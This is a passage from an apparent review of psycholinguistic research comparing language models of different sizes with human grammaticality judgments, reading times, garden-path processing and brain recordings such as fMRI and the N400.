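Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence ranks above a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe's scores rise more with model size than the scores based on sentence probability. Larger models may therefore hold more information about grammar than their sentence probabilities indicate, though this conclusion is tentative because each family has only two sizes. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when someone asks for a judgment.

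### Text and people mostly agree about grammar

Leivada and colleagues also object that a model might prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair simply because most writers follow the rules most of the time, which makes sentences like it more common in the training text. Success on such pairs therefore can't show whether a model is more like people or more like its training text.

A better test would use mistakes that writers often make but readers reject on reflection. Wang and colleagues mention "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a common error in which the verb agrees with the nearest noun. Another approach is to pick sentences on which models disagree. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) did this with nine models, including n-gram models, and asked people which sentence in each pair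 was more likely to occur. GPT-2 matched people's judgments best, but it still had significant failures.

### Larger models and unstable answers

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), Dentella, Günther and Leivada later tested whether size would solve the problem by asking Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about four constructions that earlier models had handled poorly. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. It did better than people on grammatical sentences (93.5%) and worse on ungrammatical ones (about 67%, implied by its overall score). It changed its answer between repetitions 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people.

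The researchers concluded that size helps but probably won't remove the differences on its own. However, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size, because the three models differ in training as well as in number of parameters. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed the figure of 1.5 trillion parameters for ChatGPT-4, and that model may have seen the test sentences, which were online by then.

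The difference in stability is small and depends partly on the chatbot's settings. A chatbot normally draws its answer at random, so if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.93 every time, two successive answers will differ about 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07). Always taking the more probable answer would remove nearly all of this variation. ChatGPT-4 and people did not differ significantly in accuracy when only the more frequent answer to each sentence was counted. People also judged the same ten sentences repeatedly in one sitting, so they could remember their earlier answers.

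### Asking and measuring

The wording of the request also matters. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave models the exact instructions that human participants had seen, including the two permitted answers, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people, while davinci2 and davinci3 stayed near chance. Leivada and colleagues point out that some replies were hard to score, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which counted as correct because it contained the letter C. They agree that the two newer models did better, but suspect that these models had been exposed to the sentences before.

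Davinci2 and davinci3 thus gave the right sentence the higher probability in nearly every pair but could barely judge a sentence when asked directly. This seriously complicates trends with size, because judging a sentence on request takes both knowledge of grammar and the ability to follow the instruction, and both may grow with size. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that the gap between writing grammatically and judging grammar is widest in smaller models. A rising score on direct questions could therefore come mainly from better question answering. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem, but probabilities also reflect everything else that makes a sentence likely.

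The two methods also suit different claims. Dentella and colleagues argue that a model can't count as human-like if it fails a task that people find easy, and that a probability is not a judgment until a person interprets it. This is reasonable if the claim is that a chatbot behaves like a person, but the pairs are better evidence of what a model has learned from text. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review from outside the dispute, likewise concludes that the original negative findings should be strongly qualified in light of the pair results.

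Researchers often cannot get token probabilities from the newest models and must rely on their written answers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the leading closed families, only OpenAI's GPT models still returned them across several releases. Further training to follow requests also changes a model's next-word probabilities, so Wang and colleagues tested only base models.

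Recent tests that ask models for judgments are small and cover models well behind the best of late 2026. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses 80 sets of sentences in English and Norwegian. GPT-4 got every set right for two English constructions, but only 29% of sets for one Norwegian construction.

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) asked o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, each question three times. The model accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on reflection, and the sentence about the doctor and the nurse. Murphy and colleagues see these errors as signs that the model lacks human-like grammar. But linguists call the first kind of sentence an illusion because many people accept it at first, and people were at chance on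 centre embedding in the 2023 data. A fair test would put the same sentences to people. The model's failure with an invented word, "glart", is more telling, because it accepted strings with extra copies of the word that no rule of English allows.

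## Reading times

Larger models tend to match people's sentence completions and acceptability ratings better. But beyond a fairly modest size or amount of training, models that predict text better are usually worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. There are exceptions, and researchers disagree about the cause of this trend.

### From surprisal to milliseconds

Surprisal theory holds that the less expected a word is, the longer it takes to read, in proportion to its surprisal. Researchers measure reading times mainly with eye-tracking, which records where a reader's eyes rest and for how long, and with self-paced reading. In self-paced reading, people press a button to see each new word, and the time between presses is the reading time.

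Longer and rarer words also take longer to read, and they tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore test whether surprisal adds anything to simpler properties of the word:

1. They fit a regression that predicts reading times from a baseline, such as the word's length, its position in the sentence and usually its frequency.
2. They calculate every word's surprisal from a language model, add it to the regression and fit the regression again.
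3. They compare how well the two regressions fit.

```
baseline:   time = a + b × length + c × frequency

full:       time = a + b × length + c × frequency + d × surprisal

gain in fit  =  log-likelihood of full  −  log-likelihood of baseline
```

The log-likelihood measures how probable the recorded times are according to the regression, so a larger gain means that surprisal adds more information. Many studies also include properties of the previous word or two, because a difficult word can slow reading of the next one.

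The regression fits d, the number of milliseconds per bit, separately for each language model. Making all of a model's surprisals too low by the same proportion therefore does not worsen its fit. The fit gets worse only if they are too low for some words compared with others.

### Better models, worse fit

In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Goodkind and Bicknell found this in 2018 with n-gram models and an older kind of neural network, and later studies found it with small transformers, the kind of network behind GPT models. The trend reversed with larger models trained on billions of words. In 2022, Shain and colleagues reported that the smallest GPT-2 model predicted reading times much better than GPT-3, which is about a thousand times larger.

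Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories (the Natural Stories corpus) and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials (the Dundee corpus). In all three families and on both corpora, surprisal from the smallest model improved the fit to reading times the most, and the improvement shrank steadily as model size increased.

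The early results may still be correct. Oh and Schuler ran the same regressions on the models from one early study and found that they generally predicted reading times less well than the newer models did. The fit probably improves with model quality up to a point and then declines, and the early studies used models that had not reached that point.

Memorisation of the test passages does not seem to explain why larger models do worse. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found the same decline in models whose training text had been filtered to exclude those passages.

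### Names and other rare words

Oh and Schuler looked for groups of words on which errors in predicted reading times grew most with model size. Names came first in both corpora, and other nouns and adjectives were also prominent. For these words, the regressions predicted reading times that were too short, and the largest models' surprisals were typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models'.

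An invented example shows how this reduces the fit. Suppose people take 200 milliseconds to read a word, plus 10 for each bit of their own surprisal. They come to the name of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, which few of them know:

| | Probability of "Ramanujan" after "Srinivasa" | Surprisal | Reading time at 10 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 300 ms |
| Small model | 1/256 | 8 bits | 280 ms |
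| Large model | 1/2 | 1 bit | 210 ms |

The small model's prediction is 20 milliseconds too short, and the large model's is 90 too short. Raising the rate to 20 milliseconds per bit increases the large model's prediction for the name to only 220. It also makes the prediction for "would" too long. If that word has a surprisal of 2 bits for readers and both models, people read it in 220 milliseconds, but the prediction is now 240.

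Oh and Schuler found errors of both kinds. Because larger models' surprisals are lower overall, the regressions estimated more milliseconds per bit for those models. This made the predicted times too long for words such as "would" and conjunctions, whose surprisal differs little between small and large models.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced the decline mainly to rare words. They tested four model families on four English corpora and divided each corpus's words into fifths by frequency. In every corpus, smaller models had their greatest advantage on the rarest fifth.

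They also tested copies of the Pythia models saved during training. Up to about 2 billion tokens, surprisal differed little between model sizes, and learning to predict rare words improved the fit to reading times. After that, the larger models kept getting better at predicting rare words, while the smaller ones improved more slowly. The errors in predicted reading time for these words grew, especially for the larger models. An earlier study by two of the researchers also found that the fit peaks at about 2 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of Pythia's full training run.

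Larger models predict rare words better partly because they use more distant context. When Oh and colleagues limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens, the surprisal of rare words rose more for larger models. But larger models were also better at predicting rare words from the words just before them.

### Do readers rely on pairs of words?

Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that reading times mainly reflect the statistics of single words and short sequences. As models train, they first match these statistics more closely and then move away from them, and larger models move further. If Michaelov and Levy are right, models' fit to reading times should rise and fall with their match to these statistics.

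Their argument starts with how little time a reader has. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word before moving on. Planning an eye movement takes at least 110 milliseconds, and the movement itself takes at most about 40. Suppose the eyes land on one word at time zero and spend 250 milliseconds on it and 250 on the next. They leave the second word after 540 milliseconds, so the brain must start planning that movement by about 430 milliseconds. (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450.)

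At that point, the brain is probably still retrieving the meaning of the first word, which is associated with a brain response between about 300 and 500 milliseconds. The time spent on the second word therefore can't depend much on fully understanding the text up to and including the first. It could depend on how often the second word follows the first, because that requires only recognising the first word.

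One test of this idea used the Provo corpus, which contains eye-tracking data for 55 short passages. One- and two-word surprisal, calculated from word counts in six large collections of text, correlated best with reading times. The correlation got weaker with each increase from three words to five.

They then tested neural models, including all ten Pythia sizes, at many points in training. For each saved copy, they measured how well its surprisals correlated with two-word surprisal and with the time readers first spent on each word. Within each of the three model families, these two correlations rose and fell almost together across the saved copies, with a correlation of about 0.99 between them. On GECO, a second corpus of people reading an Agatha Christie novel, the corresponding figures were 0.97 to 0.99.

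These figures are less decisive than they look, because any two quantities that rise and then fall at about the same points in training will be strongly correlated, whatever the cause. The study also used plain correlations that did not control for word length. Frequent words tend to be short, and short words are quick to read, so word length may explain part of the advantage of n-gram-like models.

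At their best, neural models also correlated slightly better with reading times than the counts did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that these models may estimate rare sequences better or pick up similarities in meaning. They do not claim that word pairs fully explain reading.

If this is right, models match human reading times better when their predictions stay close to the counts of short word sequences in their training text. Staying close to those counts also makes their answers about the colour of bananas less like people's.

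### A sudden change in training

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, doubt that the figure of 2 billion tokens is special. They trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed between parameter updates). The models' fit to reading times peaked at very different points in training, but usually close to when the model suddenly developed specialised attention heads. In the small models they studied most closely, the peak came at about 64 million tokens.

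An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier words. One specialised type, the induction head, helps a model repeat sequences. If "Srinivasa Ramanujan" has already appeared in a text and "Srinivasa" appears again, the head finds what followed it the first time and makes "Ramanujan" more probable. Other specialised heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

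The peak coincided with this change on three corpora but not on a fourth, MECO. A model without attention layers showed no decline at the point where models with one or two layers began to get worse. Switching off individual attention heads had mixed effects, so the heads don't seem to reduce the fit directly. However, suppressing specialised heads during training lessened the decline.

Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the change affects what a model learns afterwards. This helps explain when the decline starts, but not why larger models decline more, since Pythia models of all sizes peak at around the same point. Differences in how quickly the models learn rare words better explain the effect of size.

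### Later stages of reading

A word's total reading time includes any return to it, which may reflect deeper processing than the first look does. In *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling*, de Varda and Marelli (2023) tested how well four XGLM models, with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters, predicted first looks and total times in ten languages. The smallest model was best at predicting the length of the first fixation and slightly ahead on the time before the eyes first left the word. For total reading time, the best model on average had 1.7 billion parameters. This is some evidence that larger models are better at predicting later stages of reading, but the best model was only the second smallest of the four.

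Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, studied the models' internal computations instead. A transformer processes text in a series of layers and normally predicts the next word from the last one. The researchers converted the numbers computed at each earlier layer directly into next-word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They did this for 21 models with up to 66 billion parameters and compared the results with 15 sets of human data.

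Earlier layers usually fit eye-tracking and self-paced reading times better than the last layer did. On the self-paced Natural Stories data, the average gain in log-likelihood per word was 0.0236 for the first fifth of the layers and 0.0071 for the last fifth. At their best layers, larger models generally fit reading times at least as well as smaller ones.

Larger models have more layers, so choosing the best layer gives them an advantage. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore measured what share of the larger models' inner layers beat the best last-layer result in the same model family. The share was typically about 80%, so the result does not depend on a few layers that happened to do well. With a second method of converting layers into predictions, the share was lower in several cases, sometimes below half.

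There were exceptions. In the Maze task, people choose the next word from two options, which requires more use of context. Later layers fitted these times better, but on Natural Stories larger models did worse even with their best layers. In a separate test of 13 languages, larger models still did worse in several.

Surprisals from earlier layers more closely resembled those computed from two-word counts, which is compatible with Michaelov and Levy's proposal. Large models still contain simple predictions that fit fast reading, although their later layers replace them with better ones. This evidence concerns predictions that the models normally never output, so it doesn't show that their final predictions are human-like.

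### Long contexts

Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, tested how well GPT-2 models fit reading times in four English corpora when given between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context. On most measures, the fit had a small peak at 2 to 4 tokens, dipped, and then rose again. In longer texts it was best at about 500 to 1,000 tokens. If reading times depended only on pairs of words, the extra context should not have improved the fit.

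They then tested whether long contexts help because they show who or what a passage is about. They replaced people and things mentioned more than once with pronouns, so that "the tall buffalo hunter" became "he". They changed only the context, and the models still had to predict the original words. The gain in fit from surprisal fell by 17% to 42%, depending on the corpus and measure. Replacing people and things mentioned only once generally reduced the gain less, even though it changed a similar number of tokens.

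Long contexts reduced surprisal most for names, but on average this did not reliably improve predictions of how long people spent reading them. Predictions improved more clearly for ordinary nouns and verbs. This fits Oh and Schuler's finding that names are a particular problem for predicting reading times.

The study also found an exception to the trend with size. On OneStop, a 2025 corpus with eye-tracking data from 180 people reading normally, GPT-2 with 355 million parameters predicted reading times consistently better than the 124-million-parameter version. Earlier work had found the smaller one best. But this comparison provides little evidence about models with billions of parameters.

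### Three corpora in Chinese

Zhu and colleagues trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three eye-tracking corpora. These are the gains in fit for total reading time, averaged over the later part of training:

| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
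| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The gains depend on the amount of data, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Larger models fit reading times better on the novel, but on the other two texts the fit peaked at 160 million parameters or fewer and then declined. The same models were used for all three texts, so size alone does not determine whether the fit improves or declines.

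The n-gram explanation also works on only some of these texts. For the news and encyclopedia texts, copies of the models that were closer to three-word counts mostly fitted reading times better. For the novel, the relationship was usually reversed. In the largest model, the correlation with three-word surprisal fell by 0.19 from its peak on both the novel and the news, but the gain for total reading time fell by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news.

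The type of text may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation. In English, Oh and colleagues found that smaller models also predicted reading times better on a detective novel, although many of their models were larger than the Chinese ones and were trained on more text. The Chinese results are a good reason not to generalize from one corpus.

### Attention and eye movements

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared eye movements with attention inside models instead of surprisal. They counted how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one, and used a regression to predict these counts from how strongly a model's attention heads linked the same two words. They then divided the regression's score by how well the average reader in a group predicted the others in that group.

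On this scale, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters scored 35% for resemblance to native English speakers. LLaMA models scored higher, rising from 53% at 7 billion parameters to 64% at 65 billion. All the models resembled non-native readers more, with scores of up to 70%. Instruction-tuned models scored slightly lower than base models of the same size.

Part of this apparent gain from size may come from the method. The regression combines all the heads in a layer, and larger models have more of them, from 20 per layer in the GPT-2 model to 64 in the largest LLaMA. A regression with more inputs can fit the same data more closely even if the extra inputs are no more human-like. The human data were also noisy. The average native reader's eye movements explained only about 16% of the variation in an individual's, and scores are relative to that figure, so a score of 64% means that the model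 explained about 10% of the variation.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?* (Cao and Schuler, 2025) gives an example that begins "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay" and ends "that the bill was fair." Most readers first take "that he had arranged to pay" as what the householder said. The words "that the bill" show that the clause instead identifies which builder the householder was talking to.

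Researchers gave models from five families 30 unfinished sentences, cut off after words like "that the bill", and collected 50 continuations of each. A model that has recovered from an initial misreading should continue with something like "was fair". One that hasn't may write "in two weeks", as though the householder in the sentence had arranged to pay the bill. Larger models' continuations were grammatical less often.

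Small models may have succeeded with the original sentences because they ignore earlier words, rather than because they understand the sentences better. Cao and Schuler also tried "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", which has no obvious grammatical continuation. Larger models more often continued as if the extra "that" were a typo. Small models more often treated "the bill" as the start of a new clause, apparently ignoring the earlier words.

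In another test, models had to choose between "himself" and "herself" at the end of a garden-path sentence. Larger models again tended to do worse, but the trend was weak. Two Llama 2 models did about as well as the smaller GPT-2 and OPT models, so the trend may not continue in newer or larger models. The study did not ask people to continue the sentences, so its finding that larger models recovered less often does not show that they were less human-like.

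Reading times for such sentences reveal a problem with surprisal itself. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) explains the usual test. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then use that rate to predict how much a garden path slows readers down. If surprisal accounts for all difficulty in reading, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence. Earlier studies found that the predicted delays were far too short, but Cao and Schuler note that those studies did not compare models of different sizes.

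*STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) reports a related problem when several words separate a verb from its subject. Surprisal improved predictions of reading time overall, but larger models predicted reading time at the verb no better than smaller ones, and the largest were often slightly worse.

### Less human-like models or a poor link?

Larger models' surprisals are often worse predictors of reading time. This is evidence that the models' expectations are less human-like only if reading time is a good measure of what readers expect, which is doubtful for several reasons. The delays in garden-path sentences are too long for surprisal to explain. Word frequency often predicts reading time even after researchers account for surprisal, so readers may slow down at a rare word that they fully expect. Oh and Schuler cite evidence that names such as "Elvis Presley" take longer to process than phrases such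 as "a singer", because they bring more associations to mind. A reader may therefore spend time on "Presley" even when sure that it will follow "Elvis".

The sentence-completion results support the same conclusion. When people had time to supply a word themselves, larger Pythia models ranked those answers in a more human-like order, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, but larger models in the same family were worse at predicting reading times. The models' expectations therefore can't have become less human-like in every respect, and the two measures probably reflect different stages of understanding.

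Changing the assumed relationship between surprisal and reading time does not remove the decline. Oh and colleagues used the logarithm of reading time, which lets each extra bit of surprisal add more milliseconds than the one before. Other studies had found that such a relationship suits larger models better, but Oh and colleagues still found the decline.

Some of the decline may still come from knowledge that readers lack. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words can predict names that most people have never seen. Completion tests may not detect this, because people can supply only words they know. Researchers could test it directly by asking other people to guess, from context, the rare words that large models predict well but readers spend a long time on. Wrong guesses would suggest that the models' predictions are not human-like, while correct guesses would suggest that reading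 time is a poor measure of expectation. Researchers could start with the Provo corpus, which already includes people's guesses for its words.

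## Brain recordings

Reading times depend on eye movements and button presses as well as on understanding, so researchers also record brain activity while people read or listen. Larger models' internal vectors usually predict this activity better than smaller models' do, although part of the advantage may come from the vectors' length. Larger models' surprisal predicts brain scans worse, but it better predicts the N400, an electrical response to unexpected words.

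### Vectors and surprisal

At every layer, a language model represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that also depends on the words before it. Most studies use these vectors to build an encoding model, as 22 of the 25 brain-scan studies did that López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. The procedure has four steps:

1. People listen to a story while researchers record their brain activity.
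2. The researchers run the transcript through a language model and save each word's vector.
3. For each small region of the brain, they fit a regression that gives a weight to every number in the vector, so that the weighted sum comes close to the recorded activity.
4. They use the weights to predict activity during material left out of the fitting, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

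They usually repeat this for every layer and report the best one.

The other method, also used in reading-time studies, adds surprisal to a regression. Surprisal is a single number whatever the model's size. A vector has 768 numbers in the smallest OPT model and 12,288 in the largest, and it can carry information about grammar, meaning and topic that has little to do with how expected the word was. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) found that a model's best vectors for predicting upcoming words fit brain activity worse than its other vectors. The two methods can therefore show opposite trends with size without contradicting each other.

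### Larger models' vectors fit better, up to a point

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used scans of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by several seconds. The correlation between predicted and recorded activity was about 15% higher when predictions were based on the OPT model with 30 billion parameters than on the one with 125 million. The correlation levelled off beyond 30 billion parameters.

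The length of the vectors may explain why. To allow for the delay in blood flow, the researchers gave the regression four copies of each vector, shifted by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds. The regression therefore needed 28,672 weights for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the next larger model, but they had only about 33,000 data points. The amount of brain data mattered much more than model size. Ten times as many stories improved the fit by 122%, while ten times as many parameters improved it by about 4.4%.

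In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while ten epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. These electrodes pick up activity far faster than fMRI, and the analysis used 160 that responded to language. Across four model families with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, the models' fit to the recordings improved with size up to about 7 billion parameters.

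Four of the models, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, were trained on the same text, the Pile. The larger ones fitted the brain recordings significantly better than the smallest at about a third of the electrodes. Both the smallest and the largest did much better than GloVe, a set of word vectors built from counts of which words occur near each other. Simple co-occurrence therefore can't account for the whole match with the brain.

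The benefit of size stopped at a smaller model size in *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (Oota, Rowtula and colleagues, 2026), an fMRI study of nine people listening to stories. Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion, while those with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models both scored 0.07 higher on average than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a scale where 1 is the estimated limit for a perfect model. However, the models received at most 20 preceding words, which may have hidden any advantage larger models have in following a long story.

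The three studies differ in how much brain data they had for fitting:

| Study | Recording | Approximate data points | Benefit of size ends near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI | 33,000 | 30 billion parameters |
| Hong, Wang and colleagues | Surface electrodes | 5,000 | 7 billion |
| Oota and colleagues | fMRI | 3,700 | 3 billion |

Extra parameters stopped helping sooner in studies with less data. Three studies with different methods can't establish the cause, but the plateau may be due more to the recordings than to the models. Hong, Wang and colleagues suggest something similar. Their largest models kept getting better at predicting the podcast's words, possibly because they had learned rare constructions that hardly occur in 5,000 words.

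A good fit is also weaker evidence of human-like language ability than it may seem. Oota and colleagues compressed their models by storing the parameters less precisely or deleting the smallest ones. This damaged how the models handled grammar, word forms and connections between sentences, but most methods barely changed the fit to brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues describe another study in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, fitted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. The extra text improved the models' word predictions but not their fit.

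### The vector-length objection

Extra inputs can improve a regression's fit even if they are random, which was also a concern in the study of attention and eye movements. Larger models have longer vectors, so they might fit better for this reason alone. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data More Poorly*, using eight sizes of Pythia, each both untrained and fully trained. An untrained model has the same structure and vector length as the trained one, but its parameters are random.

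They first fitted a regression to the untrained model's vectors and subtracted its predictions from the human data. Then they tested how well the trained model's vectors predicted what was left:

```
remainder  =  human response  −  prediction from untrained vectors

score      =  correlation( remainder, prediction of it from trained vectors )
```

They did this for three sets of reading times and two of fMRI data. The table gives the trend in fit as model size increases:

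| Human data | Untrained | Trained | Trained, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Eye-tracking, Dundee | Rises | No clear trend | Falls |
| Eye-tracking, Provo | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| fMRI, Natural Stories | No clear trend | Falls | Falls |
| fMRI, Pereira | Rises | Rises | No clear trend |

The first column is the strongest part of the objection. Larger untrained models fit four of the five datasets better than smaller ones, even though they have had no training on language. Some of the apparent benefit of size in earlier studies could also come from something other than learning.

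The evidence that the trend reverses is weaker for brain activity than for reading times. In the Natural Stories scans, larger trained models already did worse before the subtraction, so vector length had not been hiding the decline. In the Pereira scans, the subtraction removed a rising trend but did not produce a significant falling one. The Pereira data are also sparse. The regression for one person had about 308 sentences in one experiment and 195 in the other, fewer than the 512 numbers in even the smallest Pythia model's vector.

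The subtraction may also remove too much. An untrained model still gives different words different vectors, so a regression can learn which words go with a strong response. Trained models carry this information too. Suppose a small model explains 10% of the variation in brain activity when trained and 2% when untrained, while a large model explains 12% and 5%. If the trained vectors contain everything useful in the untrained ones, training adds 8 points for the small model and 7 for the large one, even though the large trained model is the better match overall. The large model's extra 3 points when untrained should count only if they reflect useful information about the words rather than just the larger number of predictors.

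Lin and colleagues used only the final layer. This may have put larger models at a further disadvantage, because Hong, Wang and colleagues found that the best layer came relatively earlier in larger models.

### How well do the controls work?

Defenders of the size effect have controlled for vector length in several ways. Antonello and colleagues and Hong, Wang and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and tested the predictions on new material. These steps guard against overfitting, in which the weights match chance features of the data used to fit them. But Lin and colleagues also tested on new material, and longer untrained vectors still did better, so testing on new material isn't enough to answer the objection.

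Antonello and colleagues argue that longer vectors lower the fit when brain data are limited, because the regression has too many weights to estimate. This explains the plateau in their results and suggests that longer vectors can lower a large model's fit as well as raise it. But they did not measure the effect of vector length with untrained models of each size.

Hong, Wang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to give the models' vectors equal length. They reduced every vector to 50 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps as much of the variation as possible. Larger models still fitted brain activity better, although all the correlations were lower.

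This is fairly good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but it has weaknesses. A reviewer of *Scale matters*, an earlier version of the study, noticed that the reduction seemed to lower the larger models' scores more, so the trend may be weaker with equal lengths. The paper also describes applying the reduction separately to the fitting and test data. If each set got its own 50 components, the same component could represent different things in each set, which would make the scores harder to interpret.

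The study included an untrained model only at the smallest size. Testing untrained versions of all four Pile models on the same electrodes, at every layer, would address the objection much better. For now, it seems likely that larger models' vectors match brain activity better over part of the size range, but the published gains probably overstate the effect of what the models learned.

### Surprisal and brain scans

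Vector length can't affect the results for surprisal. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) tested surprisals from 17 models, with up to 66 billion parameters, on the same two sets of scans. The Natural Stories data come from 78 people listening to stories, and the Pereira data come from people reading short passages one sentence at a time. In both, the fit got worse as model size increased. An earlier study with fewer models had found no trend in the Natural Stories data.

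The Natural Stories result is more reliable than the Pereira result. When the researchers averaged responses across participants and repeated the analysis, the decline remained significant only in the Natural Stories data. The Pereira analysis was also cruder, because it used the surprisal of a sentence's last word to predict the response to the whole sentence.

Lin and Schuler suspect that the cause is the same as for reading times, where larger models predict rare words too well. But their regressions did not include word frequency. Smaller models' surprisals track frequency more closely, so their better fit may partly reflect the brain's response to frequency itself. Adding frequency to the baseline would show how much of the decline remains.

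### The N400

The N400 is a negative voltage that electrodes on the scalp detect about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and it is larger when the word is unexpected. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) ran the sentences from eleven experiments through two language models of a type older than transformers. In most cases, when surprisal differed between two kinds of sentence, the N400 did too.

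Better language models generally predict the N400 better. *So Cloze yet so Far* (2021) cites several earlier studies with this result. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov and colleagues found that surprisal from GPT-3 explained the N400 better than the other measures they compared. *The more human-like the language model* (2022) compared 43 transformers, and the best were OPT-6.7B and GPT-J, which have between 6 and 7 billion parameters. These comparisons mix model families, so training differences may explain part of the better models' advantage.

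The trend with size is clearer when models are tracked through training. Over the first 2 billion tokens, when models improve most at next-word prediction, their surprisals fit the N400 poorly and the fit does not change. After that, the fit improves with model size and with more training text, and more text helps larger models more. By contrast, larger models and models trained on more text fit reading times worse.

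The N400 and reading times may differ because of timing, since a reader's eyes often leave a word before the N400 peaks. Surprisal from a model's later layers fits the N400 better, while surprisal from earlier layers usually fits reading times better. It is less clear why surprisal's fit to fMRI also declines. It may decline because fMRI combines several seconds of activity, including responses to word frequency and length as well as to unexpected meanings.

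The N400 also complicates the choice between "more like people" and "more like text". *So Cloze yet so Far* found that surprisal, a measure learned from text, predicted people's N400 responses better than cloze probability, which comes from other people's guesses at the next word. Part of the reason may be that cloze probability can't distinguish between words that nobody guesses, whereas a model can rate one of them as much less likely than another.

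However, surprisal does not fully explain the N400. *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (2025) used data from three experiments in German and found that surprisal was partly a measure of simple association, especially in smaller models. For example, an earlier mention of postmen might lower a model's surprisal at "mail" even when "mail" is a poor continuation of the sentence. Association also reduces the N400, but surprisal captured only part of that reduction.

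### Which meanings come closer to people's

An overall fit can hide differences between kinds of meaning. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions of meaning. They ranked the models by size as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Agreement with people's ratings increased along this ranking for eight dimensions, including movement, time and social life, but not significantly for the other two, emotion and animacy.

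The ranking relies on outside estimates of model size, so the researchers treat it as a rough order of capability. Much of the trend may also come from GPT-3.5 alone, since the other four models were all significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 was in how they related the ten dimensions to one another.

The study then compared the ratings with recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The researchers recorded one person telling eight stories and 22 others listening to them. They used the ratings to predict the speaker's brain activity, then used that prediction to predict the listeners' activity. The five models' ratings worked about as well as people's.

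To see whether they explained the same activity, the researchers calculated an overlap:

```
overlap  =  variance explained by people's ratings
            ÷  variance explained by people's and the model's ratings together
```

If people's ratings explain 9 units and adding a model's ratings for one dimension raises the total to 10, the overlap is 0.9. Overlap increased along the ranking for every dimension except emotion and causality, and it was lowest for emotion. Animacy showed a trend in the brain measure but not in the ratings.

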